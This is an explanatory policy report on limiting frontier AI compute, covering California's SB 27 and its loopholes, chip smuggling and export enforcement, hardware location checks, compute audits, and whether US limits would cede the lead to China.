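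From 1 April 2027, these developers could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. They would also face a waiting period after the last change to the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. During that period, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

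The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the wait, and its effect will depend on both. A 60% cap might require no change from a company that already uses about half its compute for R&D, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, while a 15% cap would cut that company's R&D compute by more than two thirds.

Developers would publish monthly reports on their compute, their models' capabilities, and surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the wait every quarter. From July 2027, it could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Mowshowitz interprets these powers as including absolute limits on capabilities. Before acting, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's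 *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring the bill with the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz endorses it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support it.

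April is a demanding deadline because the legislature begins its main work on 4 January, and an ordinary bill that it passes in 2027 takes effect only in January 2028. For SB 27 to take effect sooner, the legislature would have to pass it as an urgency measure, with two thirds of the votes in each house. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would block state regulation of AI model development for three years.

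SB 11, also before the legislature, is stricter than Becker's bill. It would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that probably includes SB 11. The package contains emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### Weaknesses that supporters see in the bill

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Analyzing SB 27*, although they support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. They hope the bill might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", which governments could use to agree on something more lasting, such as MIRI's treaty.

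Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could train a new model just below that size and use it for research immediately. They think such a model could probably already beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows. This depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a nine-month-old model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate given earlier, it would match one trained with about 2 × 10^26. If companies could also keep their work on small models out of the compute cap, the bill would lose much of its effect. Lifland and colleagues want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption.

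They also fear that the bill would come too late. One member of their group thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start. The others give dates later that year. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, a delay of a few months in passing the bill would matter as much as the choice of percentage.

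The bill's method of measuring compute creates another loophole. It counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer might use half of its chips for research, calculating with 16-bit numbers, and half to serve customers, calculating with 4-bit numbers. A chip can do about four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. If all the chips were equally busy, research would use 50% of the chips but account for only 20% of the operations. The developer could then report compliance with a 25% cap without moving any chips out of research. Counting chip-hours and giving better chips more weight, as Larsen and Dean recommend, would prevent this.

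Research could also move outside the company. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and its compute would not count towards the developer's cap. If the developer then bought the start-up or licensed its results, the research would escape both limits. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the forms of evasion that worry them most, because it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A law could reduce the problem by counting research that a developer funds or has a right to use, but it could not easily stop a developer from reading what a start-up publishes.

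A company might avoid the bill altogether by doing most of its experiments on smaller models, because the $1 billion threshold counts only R&D connected with models above 10^25 FLOP. $1 billion is also a large budget. At the rental prices given earlier, it would pay for five to ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP if the company spent nothing on staff.

The penalties may be too weak to stop a rich company. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by asking a court for an order or fines. The fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

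### What would a cap cost?

A cap on R&D would delay useful inventions, including the cures that Amodei predicts, along with dangerous ones. Supporters reply that moving chips from research to customers would let more people use existing models. For the developer in the table, a 25% cap could nearly double the compute for customers, from 400,000 chips to 750,000, if none of the freed chips went to safety. That would help a hospital held back by the price of running a good model, but not a patient whose disease only a better model could help cure.

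In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether capability research needs to slow down much. In Gan's economic model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the developer takes extra safety compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes that compute from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but the world is exposed to each level of capability for longer and better services arrive later.

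In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the chance to 51%. Where the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested, the best one that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is evidence for requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research rather than capping R&D compute, but it depends heavily on how much an extra chip improves safety. If safety research is limited mainly by the time people need to understand their models, more chips will help less and a delay will help more.

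The effect on smaller firms depends on where the thresholds lie. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that SB 27 protects the leading companies from competition. He replies that it restricts only those companies and puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His reply holds for a start-up well below $1 billion, which could do as much research as it could afford and might find it cheaper to rent the leading models. A start-up approaching the threshold would be in a harder position. If it had spent investors' money on chips and had no product yet, it would have to find customers for most of its computing power or leave it idle, whereas Google has billions of users to serve.

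Opponents also say that a domestic cap would give China the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

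## Can limits on chips and compute be enforced?

Governments can make it hard to move chips in very large numbers, but they have not stopped smuggling. Smugglers may have taken more than 100,000 advanced American chips to China in 2024. A limit on domestic compute would be easier to enforce in one way, because a few large companies own most of the chips and keep them in buildings the authorities can find. But inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing, which would make enforcement harder.

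### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the think tank relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of large deals. If all 140,000 were H100s in a single cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, but the chips probably went to many buyers.

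The Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year at the same pace. Black-market prices are usually higher, so the true number may be lower.

Ownership records give a very rough ceiling on how many chips could have been diverted. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million to China. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary data centers outside China, although some chips with a recorded owner may also have moved.

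These figures roughly fit Amodei's claim that the controls could keep a Chinese company from getting a million chips but not tens of thousands.

BIS has not published how many chips Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought between May 2025 and May 2026, when some exporters believed such sales no longer needed a licence. Its decision to let existing operators keep their chips suggests it thought some sales had taken place. Sellers' delivery records could show how many chips were sold, but sellers have little reason to publish evidence of sales that BIS now considers illegal.

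### Prosecutions and penalties

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

The largest known case concerns servers assembled in the United States. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert the servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At $30,000 a chip, $510 million would buy at most 17,000 chips. A new indictment added another defendant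 on 8 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The charges in that indictment are still allegations.

A smaller case has led to convictions. In December 2025 the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A month later, BIS made the H200 eligible for licensed sale to China.

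Deliberately violating the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, a much stronger deterrent than the Defense Production Act's one-year maximum. But prosecutions are slow. Almost a year passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the first indictment, and the chips could have been used to train models during that time.

The administration also claims that its export penalties are a record, 18 times those under Biden. That ratio depends heavily on which penalties are counted. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, and 18 times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion. Two of the larger recent penalties did not concern accelerators. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay about $140 million in 2025, and the toolmaker Applied Materials about $252 million in 2026.

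### A small agency with a large job

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fewer than 600 employees to oversee exports of chips and many other goods, from machine tools to chemicals. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. In 2025 it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though many of the suspected shipments passed through that region.

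The November 2026 rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more licences to review, but also makes sellers and data centers do some of the checking. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Malaysia or Singapore can send many more inspectors to a local warehouse than BIS can, so this pressure may achieve more than a modest increase in BIS's budget. The pressure will also strengthen the complaint that Washington is regulating other countries' trade.

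### The Megaspeed case

BIS began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore data-center company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, who left in August. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described these steps in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, but announced no charges and did not say how many chips were involved.

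*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron) reports that Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that both countries' investigations were continuing in late November.

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to sell them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting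 firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Other parts of the story rest on press reports:

- Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That would be up to 26,000 chips at $30,000 each. Importing them would not prove that they went on to China.
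- The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had given permission. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).
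- Singapore says it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received little, according to the same tracker, which found no public charges as of 1 December 2026.

Even if every disputed claim is false, BIS took 17 months after the inspection to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Adding a company to the Entity List requires evidence of a risk, which is much less than a criminal conviction requires. Investigators sometimes delay action to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

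### What Nvidia changed

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced new compliance measures. The board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive a week earlier, less than two weeks after he resigned. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will keep checking some customers' sites after delivery, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board. Nvidia separately announced that the board has set up a committee to oversee export controls.

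Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. At $30,000 each, those GPUs equal about two and a half days of Nvidia's data-center sales. The requirement will increase the number covered, but it applies to only one kind of customer, and Nvidia can change it at any time. The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check can rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away it can be:

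maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometres of that server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network may have caused the delay. If a chip does not reply at all, the regulator has a reason to inspect it but does not know where it is.

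Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is little compared with the value of the chips. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. However, the network would not detect a Chinese developer renting a chip that had never left Malaysia.

Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms in April 2026. The ratings are one engineer's judgement of the published research, and secret work may be further along. They include:

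| Mechanism | What it could do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Data-center inspections | Confirm that declared chips are present | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Record each chip's owner and location from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Show that a chip is within a certain distance | Near-term |
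| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Confirm that a model came from the declared computation | Needs research |
| Licensing on the chip | Slow or stop a chip without a valid licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Prevent a large run from starting until several parties sign | Speculative |

A registry and inspections work best together. The registry might list 20,000 B200s in a building in Johor, and inspectors could count the machines and read the serial numbers on a sample. Without inspections, the registry would contain only what owners chose to report.

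### Licences built into chips

With on-chip licensing, a regulator would issue a digital licence for a set period or number of operations. The chip would check the regulator's signature against a key that the manufacturer had built in. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. In one proposal, it would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar idea in processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

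One design would put up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. That total excludes some of the protection against tampering, which would take more space. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, not to prevent an owner from falsifying the count.

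Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. They cannot help enforce a limit that starts in 2027, and owners could keep using the millions of chips they already have.

The hardware also has to resist tampering by its owner. Ansari argues that this resistance need not be perfect, as long as tampering costs more than complying or leaves evidence that an inspector can find. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be extremely expensive. A hidden flaw planted during design or manufacture would be worse, since it could affect every chip of that type.

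### Objections to controls on the chip

Privacy is a problem because a record of what a chip computes could reveal trade secrets or personal data. A location check reveals much less, and billing records can show how much computing a customer used without showing its code. More detailed checks might eventually use secure hardware that confirms a fact about a computation without revealing the rest, but in April 2026 such hardware did not work across the large groups of GPUs that train frontier models. Even with better engineering, withholding information from a regulator limits what it can verify.

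The security objection is strongest against off switches. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building them into chips would be a gift to hackers. Someone who stole the regulator's keys might be able to shut down computers at hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Supporters propose splitting the authority so that no single official or government could disable chips, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. A tool that only reports a chip's location avoids most of this danger, and Nvidia can't easily object to location checks in general because it uses Fleet Intelligence itself.

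Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that the US government can monitor or disable, and buy from Huawei instead. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The risk of losing sales depends on how intrusive the control is and how good the alternatives are. For example, a buyer may accept a location check to get a much faster chip, but not an off switch.

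The objection about foreign sovereignty does not apply to chips inside the United States, but abuse is still a worry. A government that could turn off domestic computers could use that power against a political opponent. Most domestic limits do not require that power, because a court can order a company to stop.

### Counting compute at home

A regulator overseeing compute in the United States would start with much better information than BIS has about chips abroad. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and SB 27, the California bill, would probably cover five developers. Nvidia knows where it delivered its chips, utilities know who draws the power, and cloud providers keep billing records. A law could require all of them to answer an auditor's questions or face penalties.

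Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can also find most data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. The sites are recognizable mainly by their unusual cooling equipment. The Texas cluster of 20,000 B200s would draw about four times as much. The threshold comes from a single analysis, which assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Developers can also spread work over smaller sites, which are harder to find.

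An audit could work much like a check of a company's accounts. A developer with one million H100s has 720 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose it reports 180 million for R&D, 500 million for customers and 40 million idle. Auditors could check the number of chips against delivery records, compare the job logs with electricity use, and check whether customers had paid for about 500 million chip-hours. They could then pick some jobs at random and ask the engineers who ran them to explain them.

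An audit accurate to within one per cent of the total would be good enough to enforce a 25% cap on R&D, but it could miss an entire forbidden training run. One per cent of the total is 7.2 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used.

### What counts as research?

Software can recognise some kinds of work from power use, network traffic and activity on the chip. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Those tests used ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users trying to fool it.

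Even an honest developer's measured share of research would need to be corrected for classification errors. Suppose research makes up exactly 25% of the developer's work and the software misclassifies 5% of research jobs and 5% of customer jobs. The measured share would be 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 27.5%, so the developer would appear to have broken a 25% cap. A regulator who knew the error rates could correct for this, but the rates might change once companies had a reason to change how they work.

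Recognising training would not be enough in any case. An AI agent that designs experiments for a developer and one that writes software for a customer both use inference, and the chips may do nearly identical work. Auditors would have to look at who requested the job, who paid for it and where the results went. They could usually tell easily whether a paying outsider had requested a job, but would find it much harder to decide whether an internal job was research, product development or safety work, and companies would have a strong interest in how it was classified.

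The regulator would also need a common unit. Chip-hours are harder to manipulate than operations, but an hour on a B200 is worth more than an hour on an H100. Weighting each chip by TPP would count a B200 as about 2.3 H100s and an H200 as exactly one, even though the H200's memory is more than 40% faster, so it can serve customers better. A developer could use its H200s for customer work and its H100s for research, or the reverse, without changing its reported share.

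No single number suits both training and inference, but the regulator could publish a fixed weight for each type of chip and require all developers to use it. Any set of weights would slightly favor some companies, but they could not switch methods each month to improve their figures. SB 27 has no common method, and Lifland and colleagues note that developers with a wide mix of chips would benefit most from that.

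### Eighteen months without an independent check

Under SB 27, no outsider would have to check developers' monthly reports for the first 18 months of the cap, from April 2027 to October 2028. According to Lifland and colleagues, the regulator would have no power to audit them itself during that period.

A developer could do a lot of research in that time. If the developer with one million H100s reported using 25% of them for R&D but actually used 35%, the extra 100,000 chips would provide about 1.3 billion chip-hours over 18 months, enough for 19 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A fine in 2028 would not undo what the company had learned from those runs.

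The state could also discover a false report if the attorney general used the office's general power to subpoena records, or if an employee reported a violation. Both depend on somebody already having a reason for suspicion. If the law made developers keep their job logs from the first day, auditors could at least check the months before they started work, and a company that planned to lie would know its logs could be checked later.

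Auditors could begin in April 2027 with the number of chips, the total chip-hours and the share that outside customers used, since delivery, power and billing records already contain most of that information. The harder judgements about internal research could wait until auditors had an agreed definition of research. A full audit would also need trained staff and secure access to confidential systems, and if auditors rushed it, they could wrongly accuse a company or leak its secrets.

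## Would limiting American compute give China the lead?

A domestic limit would shrink the American lead in AI models, and a strict or long-lasting one could eliminate it. The best American models are only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the 25% cap on R&D described earlier might cause a delay that long. But the United States has at least five times as much AI compute as China, and Chinese developers learn a great deal from American work, so they would find it much easier to catch up than to pull ahead.

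### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, while Parrack puts it at nine to one.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes from trade data that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Customs records also don't show who uses a chip once it reaches its destination. If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as the reports cited earlier suggest, the ratio of compute in the United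 States to compute that Chinese companies can use is closer to five to one.

The gap in computing capacity is even larger between the largest sites. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates, mainly from the memory Huawei can get, that the company will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which equals about 23 million H100s. Google's TPUs add to the American total. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, and at 2%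 in 2027, on assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei.

High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. About half of Huawei's chips this year use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

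As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of China's processors will matter more. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. On very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

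These figures leave out Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, but those companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. The comparison looks somewhat better for Huawei in inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, its chip output using only Chinese memory would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model, so researchers can measure how long Chinese developers take to match an American score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The gap may have narrowed recently. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

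Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A percentage is hard to convert into months, because two models can both score near the top of an easy test but differ greatly on a hard one. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as equal in AI models, but the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

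Developers' own comparisons depend on which tests they publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep better models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider.

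### Two views of what the lead is for

Supporters of pacing want to combine export controls with domestic limits, so that the controls create a lead and American developers can use it to make their systems safe. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In December 2025, before Anthropic endorsed pacing, Tarun Chhabra told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Amodei believes that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without losing the American lead.

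Opponents of AI regulation want to use every month of the lead to get further ahead. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them", and a lobbyist who warned that differing state rules would slow American companies down. If they are right, a domestic limit wastes an advantage that has already cost Nvidia and other companies sales. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, so a government that tried to give up half of it might lose it all.

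AI systems may soon build their successors without human help. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a firm that studies China's economy, identifies a question on which much of this depends: whether whoever gets there first would gain a decisive lead, or the effects would arrive gradually. If the lead would be decisive, a delay of a few months could do the United States great harm, but the case for caution would also be stronger, because an error in a system that improves itself that quickly would be especially dangerous. If the effects are gradual, a short delay would bring less harm and less benefit.

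### How long would an eight-month lead last?

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and a domestic limit halves its rate of progress. If both rates are fractions of today's, and the lead is in months of progress at today's rate, then:

time until China catches up = lead ÷ (Chinese rate − American rate)

If China keeps its present rate, the gap closes in 8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16 months. If China slows by a quarter because it has less American work to learn from, the gap closes in 8 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 32 months.

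| American lead | China keeps its rate | China slows by a quarter | China slows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | Never |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | Never |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | Never |

The time gained for safety work is half the length of these periods. In 16 months at half speed, American developers make the progress they would otherwise have made in eight, so they gain eight months. In 32 months they gain 16. If China kept its rate, a government that wanted to keep a four-month lead would have to end the slowdown after eight months and would gain only four months.

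The 25% cap, by contrast, would cause a one-off delay of roughly five to ten months. If China kept progressing at its current rate, that could leave the two countries about level. It would not necessarily put China ahead, because a developer can copy a competitor's best model only once it exists.

### How much do Chinese developers copy?

The 32-month figure assumes that a quarter of China's progress would disappear if American progress halved. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists several ways Chinese developers benefit from American work, including smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and the use of American models in their own research. Its main focus is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Distillation may have a large effect, and tilmanr and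 Schaeffer think American companies could do more to prevent it.

Distillation probably happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the news site tokenfeed. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. In July Anthropic said distillation was helping Chinese companies close the gap rapidly (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The number of exchanges also does not show how much they improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

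An estimate by Lifland and colleagues offers a check on the assumption. They think the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely. If so, China would advance at only a third to two thirds of its present rate without new American work. If halving American progress removed half of the benefit China gets from that work, China would slow by between a sixth and a third. The assumed quarter is in the middle of this range. With these slowdowns, the formula gives 24 months for China to catch up whether the lead is four months or eight, halfway between the 16 and 32 months of the original example.

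China might not slow down at once, though. A Chinese developer that is eight months behind still has eight months of American progress to copy, and would run short only as it approached the frontier. The effect also depends on the type of limit. A cap that moves compute from research to customers could make American models cheaper for Chinese companies to use, and a waiting period would not keep new models from customers. Either rule would slow China more if American companies also got better at detecting distillation.

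*America First* also considers it very plausible that pacing American capabilities would slow open models elsewhere, if the AI researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much different factors contribute to those models is about right. It adds that companies could slow their releases of new capabilities more than their internal research. That would reduce copying while keeping most of the lead, but it would do little to address concerns about what the companies' unreleased models might do.

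Theft could affect the lead more than distillation. Lifland and colleagues say American companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign intelligence service. If China could steal an advanced model soon after an American company trained it, going faster would gain the United States very little. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security might leave them with a larger lead later.

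### What a lead in chips is worth

Better training methods now contribute more to progress than additional chips do. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, while better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every five to eight months, based on the earlier estimates of threefold to sixfold annual improvement.

Methods also spread more easily than chips. At the current growth rate, the industry's compute increases ninefold in about two years and five months. If model quality depended on chips alone, a country with a ninth of the American compute might be that far behind. If it learned every new method as soon as American developers did, it would be only 10 to 13 months behind. The actual gap is even smaller, possibly because of distillation, skilful Chinese engineering, or the large share of American compute that serves customers.

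Chips may become more important again as AI takes over more research, because the AI systems doing the research need chips to run on. Parrack argues that more compute therefore means more AI researchers, more experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. This is the main reason Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down.

Whether a limit would give China the lead depends partly on how strict it is. Suppose both countries use 60% of their compute for R&D and the United States then cuts its share to 25%. If the United States has nine times as much total compute as China, it would still have almost four times as much R&D compute, and if it has five times as much, about twice as much. If it cut the share to 5%, China would have more R&D compute in either case.

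Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Under a 25% cap, OpenAI could have used only 435,000 for R&D. A single Chinese project with every chip in the country would have had more than four times as many. Such a project seems unlikely, because it would have to take chips from every Chinese company and shut down the services running on them. But a much smaller version could still use more compute for R&D than any single American developer under the cap.

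Lifland and colleagues reply that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. A rule that officials can revise every quarter, as in SB 27, makes this easier than a fixed limit would. But officials would have to notice China's progress in time, and a Chinese developer could keep its best model secret.

### Strict controls, deals and a middle path

Rhodium Group estimates how American export policy would affect the compute gap. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented compute. In its transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips from the large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the American government enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200.

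| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group expects a ratio of six to one in 2027 without strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would double that to twelve to one. By 2030 the success of Chinese chipmakers would matter about as much as American policy.

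Rhodium Group considers a muddled middle path most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep the government from committing to either policy. China would meanwhile continue to build its own industry, so the United States would suffer many of the drawbacks of strict controls without getting the full benefit. Either of the other two policies would first require the government to stop chip smuggling and unregulated rental of compute.

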